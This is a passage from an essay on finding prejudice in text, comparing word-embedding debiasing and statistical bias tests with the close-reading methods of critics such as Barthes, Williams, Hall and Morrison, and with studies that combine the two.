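In two dimensions, let "she" be (0.6, 0.8) and "he" be (-0.6, 0.8). Their difference is (1.2, 0), so g is (1, 0). Let "nurse" be (0.8, 0.6). Its dot product with g is 0.8, and subtracting 0.8g leaves (0, 0.6), which becomes (0, 1) when rescaled to length 1.

| | Cosine with "she" | Cosine with "he" |
|---|---|---|
| "nurse" before | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| "nurse" after | 0.80 | 0.80 |

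The method leaves gender in words like "grandmother", which are gendered by definition. Raters judged 19% of the embedding's analogies to be gender stereotypes before the subtraction and 6% after it. Scores on standard tests of word similarity hardly changed.

Three years later, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that most of the association was still there. They took the 500 words that leaned most towards men in the original embedding and the 500 that leaned most towards women, and used a program to sort their adjusted vectors into two clusters without any information about gender. The clusters matched the words' original leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the adjustment. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

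The two-dimensional example is too small to show this. If the vectors had a third number that was high for words about caring for people, the subtraction would leave it unchanged, and anyone could use it to guess which occupations had been feminine. Johnson calls the general difficulty the Proxy Problem. For example, a lender might forbid its software from using race, but the software can use postcodes instead, because many neighbourhoods are racially homogeneous.

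Removing the proxies as well can discard useful information. Johnson's example is a philosophy department that hides applicants' names and judges them on their publications. Women write about 14% to 16% of papers in philosophy journals but make up about a quarter of philosophy faculty, so judging by publication counts puts them at a disadvantage. If the department ignores publications, it loses one of its main indicators of good work. If it considers them, it relies on a standard that past discrimination may have shaped. Johnson concludes that no purely algorithmic solution exists.

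### For and against removal

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues oppose removal for a different reason. They compare software to a creature that perceives and then acts, and they argue that "debiasing" distorts what it perceives when the problem is how it acts. Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a post about the draft, adds that debiasing "necessarily harms meaning". That claim is too strong, because the standard tests showed little damage, although they didn't cover women's share of occupations, the information most at risk. Gonen and Goldberg's result weakens both sides' arguments. It shows that the subtraction removed less than either side thought, so it left more of the prejudice in place and destroyed less information.

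Sociologists who study a culture have a simpler reason to leave the associations in. Kozlowski and colleagues write that embeddings contain bias because they accurately reflect cultures that are full of it. If a researcher wants to know how Americans wrote about women in 1910, debiasing would delete the evidence. Kozlowski and colleagues say that debiasing is "rarely" in a cultural analyst's interest, and they contrast this work with job advertisements and even-handed reporting, the uses for which they say Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed their method. The argument seems decisive for a historical study, but it has no bearing on whether a recruiter should use the same vectors.

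Bryson objects on political grounds in a reply to Bolukbasi and colleagues. She grants that software that uses language better might improve how people talk, but she asks who should choose what the language changes into. Textbook editors, newspaper publishers and bodies like the Académie française have long influenced usage, and people can see them doing it. A technology company that adjusted its vectors would, in her words, be making "injected subliminal cultural change". She prefers to use AI to measure the associations, so that people can decide for themselves what to change.

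However, leaving the vectors alone is also a choice, because a search engine that spreads an old stereotype influences its users. The historian Ben Schmidt (2016), in *Language is biased. What should engineers do?*, agrees that biased vectors are sometimes useful, but says it doesn't take a professional ethicist to see that a job-recommendation engine needs debiasing. He argues that telling engineers to consult ethicists before they change an embedding would in practice mean telling them to do nothing.

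Bryson's alternative is to leave the vectors as they are and filter the output with explicit rules that anyone can inspect. Bryson gives the example of software that drafts "the typical programmer likes to tie his tie in a knot" and changes "his" to "their" before anyone sees it. The advantage is that people can criticize the rule in a way they can't criticize a changed vector. But the edited sentence still mentions a tie, and most readers will still picture a man. Output filters therefore have a proxy problem too, and somebody still has to write the rules. The further training that developers now give language models has a similar aim, but it changes the model's internal numbers, so outsiders can't read it as a list of rules.

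For most products, it therefore makes sense to keep the original vectors, correct how the product uses them, and test the result on people's cases. Subtraction can be part of the correction if it measurably reduces unequal treatment.

### Harmful to whom?

Such a test requires someone to say what the harm would be. In 2020, Su Lin Blodgett, Solon Barocas, Hal Daumé III and Hanna Wallach reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and found that many didn't. Some gave no reason why the behaviour they measured was bad, and others gave one that didn't match their measurements. About a fifth mentioned the unfair distribution of things like jobs or loans as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. The reviewers ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. Daumé had raised a similar problem in a 2016 comment under the Princeton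 CITP post, writing that he couldn't work out what "bias is meaning" meant.

Later reviews give little sign that the field has improved, though none repeats the 2020 count. In 2022, Hannah Devinney and colleagues reviewed nearly 200 articles on gender bias and found that most didn't explain what they took gender to be. In 2023, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues examined 90 bias tests for language models and found that the designers often left central points unstated or ambiguous. Some papers do better, such as the one by Hofmann and colleagues, which names a group, speakers of African American English, and tests models' decisions about jobs and criminal convictions.

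Deciding whether an association is a prejudice can require knowing what it would mean to different people. People stigmatise mental illness more than physical illness, and the draft by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues reports the same pattern in word embeddings. They ask whether this is a prejudice and who should decide. In the published tests, the association was between mental illness and words for "temporary". A patient might find that encouraging, because it suggests recovery, but an insurer might take it to mean that depression is a passing mood and not a reason to pay for treatment.

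To choose between these readings, one has to know how insurers, employers and doctors have treated the two kinds of illness, and whether people have lost money or care because others expected their depression to pass. One also has to ask people with depression how they hear the word, since they may object to something a researcher would consider kind. The software's purpose matters too, because an association that could deprive a patient of treatment in a program that assesses insurance claims may be the main finding in a study of how newspapers write about depression.

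## How do cultural critics find prejudice in a text?

Finding out whether newspapers belittle depression by calling it temporary requires reading the articles, and cultural critics specialise in that kind of reading. They seldom write out their methods as procedures, but in the best-known works readers can follow the steps from a detail to a conclusion and ask what would have disproved it.

### A photograph on a magazine cover

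The French critic Roland Barthes wrote a short essay each month for about two years, on subjects such as wrestling, toys and soap powder. *Mythologies* (Barthes, 1957) collects these essays and adds a long one about his method. Barthes says he was annoyed that newspapers and common sense so often presented the results of history as natural.

His main example is a cover of the magazine *Paris-Match* that he saw at the barber's. It showed a young Black soldier in French uniform, saluting with his eyes raised, probably towards the French flag. Barthes analyses the picture with Saussure's idea of a sign, which joins a signifier, such as a sound or an image, to a signified, the concept it stands for. A bunch of roses, for example, can signify passion. On the cover he finds one sign built on top of another:

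| | Signifier | Signified |
|---|---|---|
| First level | The printed image | A Black soldier is giving the French salute |
| Second level | The saluting soldier | France is a great empire, and all its sons serve it faithfully, whatever their colour |

Barthes calls the second level of meaning a myth. It is hard to dispute because nobody has stated it. A reader could demand evidence for the sentence "France's colonial subjects serve her gladly", but the photograph shows only a man saluting. It also leaves out nearly everything about his life that might complicate the message. Barthes writes that myth "transforms history into nature", so that an empire with a violent past seems natural.

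An ingenious critic could give almost any photograph a second meaning, so Barthes relies on repetition. He takes an idea that recurs in different forms as a sign of intention. He says that pictures of a French general decorating a one-armed Senegalese man, or a nun handing tea to a bedridden Arab, could express the same idea of empire. But he offers these as possibilities and doesn't count what the French press printed. If colonial soldiers appeared on a year's covers as often in mutiny as on parade, his reading would be much weaker.

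Barthes has firmer evidence in a headline from the newspaper *France-Soir*, which announced in enormous type that vegetable prices had begun to drop. He thinks the headline credits the government. Two lines below, in small type, the paper added that the season had helped. Anyone with the page can check the difference in type size. But the headline, as he quotes it, doesn't mention the government, so he supplies that part from his knowledge of the national press. In his preface he asks whether he is reading significance into such things, answers "no doubt", and adds that readers will easily see where he stands.

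### A word that people argue about

The Welsh critic Raymond Williams studied single words. In *Keywords* (1983; first edition 1976), he describes how the project began. When he returned to Cambridge in 1945 after four and a half years away at war, people seemed to be using "culture" in new ways. Before the war, he had heard it used in teashops to mean social superiority, and among his friends to mean writing poems or making films. Now literary scholars used it for a central set of values, and other people used it for a whole way of life, as in "Japanese culture". Some years later he looked the word up in the *Oxford English Dictionary* and found that the changes he was trying to understand had begun in the early nineteenth century.

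Williams collects dated examples of a word that people find difficult, separates its senses, and asks who used each sense and which other words came with it. "Culture" led him to "class", "art", "industry" and "democracy". His entry on "culture" goes back to the Latin *colere*, which could mean to inhabit, cultivate, protect or worship, but he is more interested in how the senses later diverged and does not treat the oldest as the correct one.

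Williams infers a conflict from this variety. If people with different experiences and interests keep using a word in different senses, a better dictionary won't settle the matter, because the senses are part of what they disagree about. A dominant group may also try to enforce its own usage as the proper one, which makes everyone else look ignorant. Williams, who came from a working-class family, had some experience of this when he first raised questions about "culture" and people gave him the impression that his education was incomplete.

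An earlier quotation can overturn a history of this kind, and so can evidence that people on the other side used the word in the same sense. Williams admits that this could easily happen. The dictionary's editors did most of their work between the 1880s and the 1920s, and he finds the orthodox opinions of that period in its entries on political words. Writing also lags behind speech. A supplement to the dictionary cited one of Williams's own articles for the modern general sense of "communications", though he knew that people had used the word that way in conversation much earlier.

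A model with one vector per word would lose the disagreement over meaning that interested Williams, though separate models for different periods or groups would recover some of it. Williams did not expect too much from his own method either, and thought that understanding the complexities of "class" would contribute very little to resolving actual class struggles.

### Viewers who disagree

Barthes distinguishes the ordinary reader, who absorbs a myth, from the critic, who sees through it, but he doesn't ask whether ordinary readers differ among themselves. The theorist Stuart Hall made that question central to the study of television. In *Encoding/Decoding* (1980), he argues that broadcasters present events in a form that favours one interpretation, which he calls the preferred reading, but cannot guarantee that viewers will adopt it.

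Suppose a television programme argues for holding down wages in the national interest. A viewer in what Hall calls the dominant position accepts that everyone must take less pay to fight inflation. A viewer in the negotiated position agrees in general but is still willing to strike for better pay at work. A viewer in the oppositional position fully understands the argument but hears "class interest" every time a speaker says "national interest".

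The critic works out the preferred reading from a programme's choice of speakers, pictures and terms. This does not establish how viewers interpreted the programme, and Hall writes that his three positions "need to be empirically tested and refined". He expects interpretations to form patterns rather than vary randomly from person to person. Interviews could prove him wrong, for example by showing that viewers' interpretations had no connection with their place in society. Until someone has done the interviews, a racist preferred reading is evidence about a programme and the people who made it, but not about its audience. Similarly, a WEAT score alone is not evidence of how readers interpret the texts it is based on.

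Hall also questions the distinction between what a word denotes and what it connotes. He finds the distinction useful for analysis but doesn't think literal meanings are free of ideology. Some may seem literal only because nearly everyone has accepted them.

### The hermeneutic circle

Each of these critics explains a detail by something larger, such as an empire or a class conflict, but they know that larger thing partly through other details of the same kind. Philosophers call this the hermeneutic circle (hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation). For example, a reader needs some idea of the whole work to understand a sentence, but can only get that idea from the work's sentences.

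Readers go back and forth between the parts of a text and the whole. Someone who sees "lazy and dishonest" in the invented essay about the Orvians may take the writer for a bigot, until the rest of the sentence shows that the writer is quoting a pamphlet to attack it. The whole can also be larger than one text, since a critic may need to know the genre, the author's other books or the politics of the time.

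The circle is a problem only when the reader has already decided what the whole means and makes every detail fit, so that no detail can change the interpretation. One safeguard is to look for passages that would be surprising if the interpretation were right.

### "Saw he had seen"

In *Playing in the Dark*, Toni Morrison (1992) interprets one sentence from Ernest Hemingway's novel *To Have and Have Not* (1937). Harry Morgan, who hires out his fishing boat, narrates this part of the novel. Three other men are on board: Johnson, a customer who can't fish; Eddy, a drunk; and a Black crewman whom Harry calls by a racial slur and never by a name.

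Morrison begins by working out who must be steering the boat. Harry is coaching Johnson and Eddy is too drunk to be trusted, so it must be the crewman, although Harry has told the reader that the man only reads and sleeps apart from cutting bait. Then flying fish appear ahead, a sign of promising waters. The crewman is facing forward at the wheel, so he should see them first, and he does. One would expect him to call out, but he has not yet spoken in the novel, and he doesn't now. Instead, Harry reports that he looked and "saw he had seen a patch of flying fish burst out ahead".

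The phrase is odd because Harry could see the man pointing, or see the fish for himself, but he could hardly see that somebody else had already seen them. Morrison calls it "improbable in syntax, sense, and tense", and concludes that Hemingway risked it to avoid letting a Black man speak. She also compares the crewman with Eddy, who is no use on the boat, although Hemingway lets him talk and tells us what he looks like. "Eddy is white, and we know he is because nobody says so," she writes. Similarly, people say "male nurse" because they assume a nurse is a woman unless told otherwise.

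Morrison's chapter on Hemingway goes on to a larger claim, that he uses such nameless Black figures to establish the superiority of his white characters, in this novel Harry and his wife Marie. The argument therefore has several steps, and different evidence would weaken each of them:

| On the page | Morrison's inference | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The crewman sees the fish first, but only Harry tells us so | Hemingway needed the man's eyes and did not want his voice | White crewmen in Hemingway who also spot fish without a word |
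| "Saw he had seen" | He accepted a clumsy sentence to keep the man silent | The same construction where a white character does the seeing |
| Eddy talks and has a physical description | The silence goes with race, not with usefulness | A white crewman as blank as this one |
| The crewman has no name and no speech | His blankness makes Harry look more commanding | Scenes in which a Black character's words or actions show Harry up |

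The most ingenious step in Morrison's reading is from the clumsy phrase to a motive, but it has a gap. Hemingway could more easily have kept the man quiet by writing that Harry looked and saw flying fish. Nobody would have missed the crewman. Morrison answers that the man at the wheel had to see the fish first, so leaving him out would have made the scene implausible. That is reasonable, but it means that Hemingway credits the crewman with the sighting while withholding his voice.

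In *Playing in the Light*, Toni Knott argues that Morrison's reading of the novel misses Hemingway's irony, which is meant to teach readers how hard it is to judge people by appearance. The fishing scene gives this some support. Harry says that the crewman does almost nothing, but the man steers the boat and notices the fish before Harry does. A reader may conclude that Harry is a poor judge of his crew, and that the awkward sentence and the slur are his, not Hemingway's.

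The choice between the two readings depends on whether the rest of the novel encourages readers to see past Harry or to side with him. In *The Color Fetish*, Morrison (2017) returned to the book 25 years later and argued that Hemingway manipulates colour to win readers' approval for the otherwise disreputable Harry. If she is right, irony can't excuse much. The sentence alone supports only the conclusion that either the narrator or the author is avoiding the crewman's voice.

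### The same sentence as counts

A program that counts co-occurrences would record very little of this. The slur is the sentence's second word and "seen" is its fifteenth, so a program with a window of five words on each side would not connect them. Within the sentence, it would link the slur only with "the", "was", "still", "taking", "her" and "out". "Her" refers to the boat, but researchers' lists of words for women usually include "her", so the sentence would very slightly strengthen the link between the slur and women.

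The program would also link "he" with both "saw" and "seen", as it would in thousands of harmless sentences. It would have no record of the shout that Hemingway didn't write. Its count of the slur with "shouted" would be 0, the same as its count with an unrelated word like "bicycle".

If writers seldom let Black characters speak, a large enough body of text could show it, because words such as "said" would appear near references to those characters less often than chance predicts, making the PMI negative. But the usual switch to PPMI deletes this evidence. A researcher who suspected a silence could keep the negative values, or count how many lines each character speaks. That would test Morrison's claim about the novel better than any single sentence can. However, it would not identify the moment when the silence became difficult to keep up, which is her reason for thinking that it was more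 than an oversight.

### Conclusions fixed in advance

The best-known complaint about readings like Barthes's and Morrison's comes from another literary scholar, Rita Felski. In *The Limits of Critique* (2015), she borrows the phrase "hermeneutics of suspicion" from the philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who used it for the way Marx, Nietzsche and Freud looked for hidden and unflattering meanings. She thinks this attitude has become routine in literary studies, where critics assume that a text is concealing something, treat it like a suspect, and either find it guilty of supporting the powerful or praise it for resisting them. She calls the result "autopilot argument". In an earlier article, *Suspicious Minds* (2011), she wrote that one pleasure of this kind of reading is constructing plots like those of detective fiction.

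*To Have and Have Not* supports the complaint. In its second part, another Black crewman, Wesley, has a name and talks, mostly to complain about a gunshot wound. Although Wesley seems to contradict the claim about silence, a critic can say that his complaints also make Harry look superior, since Harry is wounded too and bears it more quietly. If a silent Black man and a talkative one both confirm the theory, it is hard to see what evidence would count against it.

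Morrison's defenders can reply that the claim still rules some things out, such as a Wesley whose advice saved the boat or whose judgement of Harry the novel endorsed. But a critic has to name such counterexamples before looking for evidence. The novel's structure is a further difficulty, because Hemingway said, according to EBSCO's guide, that he had conceived it as separate short stories. If so, the silence in one part and the complaints in another may not belong to a single design, which would weaken an argument that moves from part to whole.

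Statisticians can have this problem too. Caliskan and colleagues looked only for associations they already expected, but they fixed their word lists and formula beforehand, so their test could have failed to find them. Critics rarely fix their method in advance. Their readings are checked afterwards, when someone like Knott goes back to the same pages and argues that they support a different conclusion.

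Felski doesn't want critics to give up suspicion altogether. She says her own earlier work owes a good deal to it, and she objects mainly to the idea that it is the only serious way to read. She also accepts that suspicious reading has a standard of evidence. To be credible, a critic has to stay close to the wording and show that others could have found the same meaning there. Morrison meets this standard better than Barthes because readers can look up the sentence she discusses but have to take Barthes's word for what *Paris-Match* usually printed.

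### Hidden or in plain sight?

In *Surface Reading* (2009), Stephen Best and Sharon Marcus question whether a text's important meanings are hidden. They describe "symptomatic reading", in which the critic treats gaps and oddities in a text as symptoms of something it represses, and they name *Playing in the Dark* as one of two books from the 1990s that show how influential the method became. Their doubts come partly from politics. Photographs of torture at the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq spread across the internet at once, and nobody needed a trained critic to reveal what they showed.

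They recommend paying more attention to what a text openly presents. One version, which Marcus calls "just reading", takes friendships between women in Victorian novels as friendships. Earlier critics had often seen them as a cover for desires that the novelists could not mention, and had assumed that the marriage plot pushed these friendships aside. Marcus found that female friends usually remain central to such novels, which the earlier critics had overlooked because they were searching for a secret.

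On the fishing boat, too, much of the prejudice is on the surface. Harry calls the crewman by a slur in the sentence itself, and a reader needs no theory of repression to notice it. Morrison adds that the odd syntax suggests that keeping the crewman silent took some effort. If she is right, that is a further fact about the writing, and a reader could miss it even after noticing the slur. Her evidence is also less hidden than the label "symptomatic" suggests, because the strange phrase and Eddy's description are both in plain view and she infers only the motive.

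### From a few texts to a culture

Critics often draw conclusions about a whole society from one novel or photograph, and their evidence is weakest at this step. Felski observes that they may present a close reading as proof that a work upholds or undermines the social order, without tracing how the work influenced anyone. "Where is the evidence for causal connections?" she asks. To answer her, a critic would have to find out who read the book, what they made of it and what they did as a result. Hall's argument is another reason to seek this evidence, since viewers and readers can resist what they understand.

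The choice of passages adds to the difficulty. A critic who quotes one telling sentence from a long novel may have passed over fifty that suggest the opposite. Critics can answer that they choose a passage because it is unusual, since a writer's assumptions are easiest to see where they cause trouble. This is a good reason to study the sentence about the flying fish, but it doesn't make it typical. To show what is typical, a critic has to read widely. Best and Marcus mention Marc Angenot, who examined everything published in France in one year to find out what people could ordinarily say. Few critics read on that scale, and those who do have less time for each sentence.

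Critics can also test a reading by checking whether it holds for other texts. Morrison's remark about Eddy implies that writers generally leave whiteness unstated and mention it only when something makes it unexpected. Another reader can note whose race the narrator mentions in a novel that Morrison never discussed. If the narrator labels white characters as often as Black ones, the generalisation fails for that book. If the pattern holds across many books by authors with different politics, it becomes hard to dismiss as a critic's invention, although it would still describe what novelists took for granted and not what their readers believed.

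## What happens when both methods are applied to the same material?

A program could help test Morrison's remark about unstated whiteness by searching thousands of novels for descriptions of characters, but someone would still have to read the passages it found to decide what the omissions mean. Several scholars in literary history and in studies of prejudice have tried combining the two methods on one body of text.

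### Ambiguity in Milton

In *Seven Types of Ambiguity* (1930), the English critic William Empson argued that a line of poetry can work because it has several meanings at once. One of Shakespeare's sonnets compares an ageing man to winter branches, "Bare ruined choirs, where late the sweet birds sang". Empson lists reasons why choirs suit the branches: choirs are places where people sing, they are wooden, the singers sit in rows, and Protestants had left the monasteries in ruins. A reader doesn't have to choose between these reasons.

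In a 2018 article, the literary scholar Michael Gavin compared Empson's approach with a vector space that he built from 18,351 English documents of 1640–1699. He queried the space with single words and groups of words from *Paradise Lost*. A query returns the words with the most similar vectors, so it shows what Milton's contemporaries wrote about in similar terms. If a word had several senses, the query may return words from several subjects.

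Empson might have objected, since he wrote that no word "can be reduced to a finite number of points", and that words could not convey the points anyway. In *Vector adaptation*, a set of notes on his software, Gavin replies that vector models exist precisely to convey meaning as an array of points. This answers only the second half of the objection, because a few hundred numbers are still finite, and a list of neighbours doesn't show which of a word's senses matter in a particular line.

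Benzon discusses eighteen of the same lines in *Computation, Semantics, and Meaning* (2018), where he separates semantics from meaning. He borrows from the philosopher John Searle, who calls something ontologically subjective if it exists only in somebody's experience. Colour is an example, although people can still agree about colours by matching samples. For Benzon, a poem's meaning also exists only in its readers' experience, while a vector space is an object anyone can inspect. Gavin's model, his queries and Milton's text are separate, and explicit steps connect them, whereas a critic who applies a theory to a poem makes the connection in their head. Benzon adds that being objective in this sense doesn't make a model true.

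Gavin's steps can't be repeated exactly. He apologises in his online notes for not keeping the scripts that drew his charts, and he no longer knows exactly which settings he used, so people who follow his instructions will get slightly different layouts and lists of similar words. He trusts that this doesn't affect his main points, and he may well be right, but nobody can check by redrawing the original charts, whereas anyone can check Empson's quotation against the sonnet. A repeatable measurement can also be wrong every time, like the false lean towards men that Valentini and colleagues found in shuffled text.

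### "Wit" in Dryden

In *Spaces of Meaning* (2019), Gavin and three colleagues then used the method to examine a single word, "wit", in *MacFlecknoe*, John Dryden's satire in which the king of Nonsense chooses Dryden's rival Thomas Shadwell as his heir. They trained word2vec on 18,752 documents from the same sixty years. At the time, "wit" meant quickness of mind, especially in talk. Its nearest neighbours in the model include "invention", "eloquence" and "fancy" and, more surprisingly, "argues" and "indeed". Gavin and colleagues explain that people seldom mentioned wit without judging it. Writers showed off their own ingenuity while attacking other people's sophistry, so "wit" came to share neighbours with the vocabulary of argument.

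Gavin and colleagues compared these neighbours with the words that Dryden uses near "wit" in the poem. Only four words appeared in both lists: "wit" itself, "learning", "sure" and "shew" (an old spelling of "show"). Many of Dryden's other words concern the theatre, kingship or inheritance, such as "reign", "realms" and "father". They conclude that Dryden moved wit from learned argument to dramatic poetry and used a royal succession to rank the poets. A few words, including "lard" and "toyl", did not fit any group. These led them back to odd phrases such as "beams of wit" and "kilderkin of wit" (a kilderkin is a small cask), which they read as early signs of the modern idea of originality.

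The model mainly contributes a record of ordinary usage. A critic who says that Dryden used "wit" unusually has to rely on having read a lot of other books, whereas the model lets anyone look at the comparison. But the royal words prove little about "wit", because they would appear near almost any word in a poem about a coronation. A better test would be whether they cluster around "wit" more than around Dryden's other nouns. The model also does not capture the irony. When the king says that Shadwell "never deviates into sense", he means it as praise but Dryden means it as an insult, and the word counts would be the same if both were sincere.

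Stoltz and Taylor (2020), in *Cultural Cartography with Word Embeddings*, compare this use of a model to navigation. A scholar locates one text within a space built from many others, as a sailor finds a ship's position from the stars on one night. The alternative is to build a separate space for each period, as Kozlowski and colleagues did for class. Stoltz and Taylor stress that neither procedure replaces interpretation.

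An example in *Spaces of Meaning* shows why someone has to read the passages behind a model's similarity scores. The words closest to "woman" in the model include "husband", "wife" and "maid", but also "wench" (a cosine of 0.51) and "whorish" (0.50). The last two look like plain contempt, but preachers repeating Proverbs could be responsible for part of the similarity between "woman" and "whorish". "Whorish woman" is a phrase from the King James Bible, and each time a preacher quotes the verse, both words appear in the same context. That part of the similarity would reflect what preachers quoted, not how writers described the women they knew. It still wouldn't be harmless, since sermons taught people what to think of women.

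### Obesity in the *New York Times*

Sociologists had already done much of the interpretive work on obesity. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster (2020), in *Machine learning as a model for cultural learning*, collected 103,581 *New York Times* articles from 1980 to 2016 that contained words such as "obesity", "diet" or "fat". They trained word2vec on the articles and drew lines for gender, morality, health and class. They then trained 25 more models, each on a random 90% of the articles, and called a result robust only if it appeared in all 25. This protects against results that depend on a handful of articles. But any two of the 25 models share about 90% of their articles, so they would also share any distortion that runs through the whole newspaper.

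In general, the models linked words for obesity with women, immorality, ill health and low social class. Earlier studies, several of which used the same newspaper, had found much the same by reading. The details agree less well:

| | Earlier studies | Word embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Articles on overweight discuss women more than men, and articles on eating disorders do so even more | Nearly all words for obesity lean towards women, and words for eating disorders lean furthest |
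| Morality | The press blames fat people for their weight but presents people with eating disorders as victims | Words for obesity and for eating disorders both lean towards immorality |
| Class | The press links obesity with low status and anorexia with high status | Words for both lean towards low status |
| Slenderness | Scholars treat the various words for it as equal signs of health, virtue and status | "Slender" leans towards all three, but "thin" leans towards immorality and has no consistent class |

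On gender, the embedding adds to the earlier work. "Obese" leaned towards women almost as strongly as "slender", and "diet", "exercise", "healthy" and "unhealthy" also leaned towards women. The newspaper may therefore link obesity with women partly because it links health and weight in general with them. Someone who read only the articles about obesity could easily miss this, because the pattern shows only in comparison with other words.

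The earlier readings are better evidence about morality. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster built their morality line from words for purity and impurity, and it had a cosine of 0.55 with their health line. A word for an illness will therefore tend to score as immoral, whether or not the writer blames the patient. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster take this overlap as support for the view that moral and medical judgements of fat reinforce each other. That may be true, but the overlap also means the measure can't easily separate the two. They also cite, as signs of immorality, that "self induced" is one of the nearest phrases to "bulimic" and that "addict" is close to "anorexic". But a doctor can write about self-induced vomiting without reproach, and a writer can present a girl with anorexia as blameless and mention addiction in the next sentence.

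The disagreement about class may have a similar cause. Most words for health and weight leaned towards low status, even "diet", and Arseniev-Koehler and Foster suggest that newspapers often discuss illness together with its cost. If so, "anorexia" could score low because it is an illness, even if most patients in the stories came from well-off families.

The difference between "slender" and "thin" is the most interesting new result, but "thin" also describes soup, ice and excuses. When Arseniev-Koehler and Foster checked how the articles used "fat", they found that it usually meant the nutrient, so they did not treat it as a word for people's bodies. The same check on "thin" would show how much of the result concerns people.

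They also offer word2vec as a model of how newspaper readers come to hold these associations, because they think that people, too, learn partly by prediction, but they did not compare their obesity results with what readers think. The best evidence they cite that news influences readers is a 2014 experiment by Saguy and colleagues, which found that the way an article presents obesity can increase prejudice against fat people, compared with a control article.

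### Narratives of the American South

Arseniev-Koehler and Foster measured gender and class separately. According to the theory of intersectionality, separate measurements can miss a good deal, because categories like race and gender combine to produce experiences that neither produces alone. The idea was named in 1989 by the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, whose examples include a lawsuit by Black women against General Motors. The court would not let them combine claims of race and sex discrimination and pointed out that the company had hired women, although those women were white.

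Nelson (2021), in *Leveraging the alignment between machine learning and intersectionality*, applied intersectional theory to first-person narratives of the nineteenth-century South, many of them by people who had been enslaved. She trained a word embedding on the narratives and compared the positions of Black men, Black women, white men and white women with five areas of social life: politics, the economy, culture, the home and authority. She estimated uncertainty using 40 more models trained on random samples of the sentences, and published these models with her code as *measuring intersectionality*.

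The gap between races was widest in the area of culture, and the gap between genders was widest in the home. Black and white women differed in their relation to the economy. In the embedding, Black men were closer to authority than white women were, although white women had real power over enslaved men. This last result is valuable because it shows that the embedding doesn't simply record who gave the orders. A reader might miss it in any single narrative, where the mistress of the house commands and the enslaved man obeys.

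The way one represents a combined group matters a great deal here. In slides for a talk, Nelson (2020) adds word vectors together to stand for Black women and Black men. If each sum contained just one word for race and one for gender, the arithmetic would work against the theory:

(black + woman) - (black + man) = woman - man = (white + woman) - (white + man)

The vector difference between Black women and Black men would be the same as the one between white women and white men. Cosines could still differ a little because they also depend on the lengths of the vectors, but this variation would be unrelated to Crenshaw's argument. Separate vectors for phrases such as "colored woman" would avoid the problem, because a program would learn them from passages about Black women.

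Nelson finished with a close reading of several narratives, guided by counts of the words closest to her measures, and she says it confirmed the results. This step was necessary because most of the narratives oppose slavery. A man who had escaped might describe his owner's library to show what he had been denied. His description would strengthen the model's link between white people and culture, even though he meant it as a protest. A reader can recognize the protest, but the choice of passages matters. Passages that contain the words Nelson counted are likely to agree with the model, so a stricter check would include some where the pattern ought to fail.

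### Finding stereotypes or making them?

Nelson used four groups instead of two, but she still had to choose them before measuring anything. Mandell (2019), in *Gender and Cultural Analytics*, asks whether researchers who sort their material into "male" and "female" find stereotypes or make them. A "stereotype" was originally a solid printing plate, cast from a page of movable type, that could reproduce the page but not change it. Mandell thinks statistical results can become fixed in the same way. But she doesn't want feminist critics to give up counting, because bad statistics about gender would then go unchallenged.

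Mandell's examples mostly concern the gender of authors. In a 2013 book, Matthew Jockers reported that a program could identify a novelist's gender 80% of the time and a novel's genre 67% of the time, and he called gender a strong signal. But there were two genders and eleven genres, so random guessing would get the gender right half the time and the genre one time in eleven. The program was 1.6 times as accurate as guessing for gender and more than seven times as accurate for genre (Mandell says eight).

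Another researcher, Jan Rybicki, tried to work out the gender of anonymous novelists in a library of early women's writing. Word lists from Jockers and from the psychologist James Pennebaker failed to sort the novels, so he made a new list from them. He also left out some authors who upset the results, calling them "troublemakers". At Mandell's request, he then compared two novels and two political essays by Mary Wollstonecraft with works by two men. Her novels were closest to William Godwin's and far from her own essays. In this small test, genre mattered more than the author's gender.

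The same criticism applies to embeddings. A line from "he" to "she" gives every word a position, even if no writer ever thought of the word in terms of gender. The result can also depend on the researcher's word lists, as Antoniak and Mimno showed.

Mandell quotes a reply by the literary historian Ted Underwood, who says that computers no longer need simple categories. A researcher can give a book contradictory labels, record who assigned each one, or replace a label with a probability. Mandell largely agrees and suggests categories such as "women writing as men". Such categories would help, but somebody has to read the books and their title pages to assign them.

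Choosing a category in advance doesn't guarantee the result either. Underwood and David Bamman studied novels from 1780 to 1989 and found that gender became harder to predict over time. They could see the division weaken only because they kept measuring it. It seems fair to say that researchers have found a stereotype when their procedure could also have failed to find one, and Rybicki made that failure less likely by removing the troublemakers.

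### From a pattern to an interpretation

The critic Stanley Fish made a more general objection to stylistics, the linguistic study of literary style, in a 1972 talk to the English Institute, published as *What Is Stylistics and Why Are They Saying Such Terrible Things*. One of the scholars he criticised, Louis Milic, had counted grammatical features in Jonathan Swift's prose and taken Swift's many lists as evidence of a fertile and well-stocked mind. But the same lists could suggest a man who couldn't decide what to leave out. Fish complained of "the absence of any constraint" on the step from describing a pattern to interpreting it. He also argued that the patterns are themselves products of interpretation, since somebody has to decide what to count.

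The objection applies to several of the studies above. Nothing in the model required Gavin and colleagues to read "lard" and "toyl" as signs of a new idea of originality, or Arseniev-Koehler and Foster to read "self induced" as a sign of blame. Underwood (2017) writes in *We're probably due for another discussion of Stanley Fish* that scholars who use numbers have moved on from Fish without much agreement about why or how.

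Evidence from outside the text can constrain an interpretation. Kozlowski and colleagues interpreted one of their lines as social class and then compared it with a survey. If Americans had rated opera as working-class, that would have counted against the interpretation. *Unjust Readings* offers a more modest answer, that critics who use computers have to state how they get from the result to the reading. This makes a weak step easier to notice but doesn't strengthen it.

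Close reading has the same gap, as when Morrison infers Hemingway's motive from a clumsy phrase, but readers can check her inference against the rest of the novel. A critic interpreting a list of similar words has no surrounding scenes to consult unless somebody goes back to the sentences that produced the list.

### Are the numbers themselves sound?

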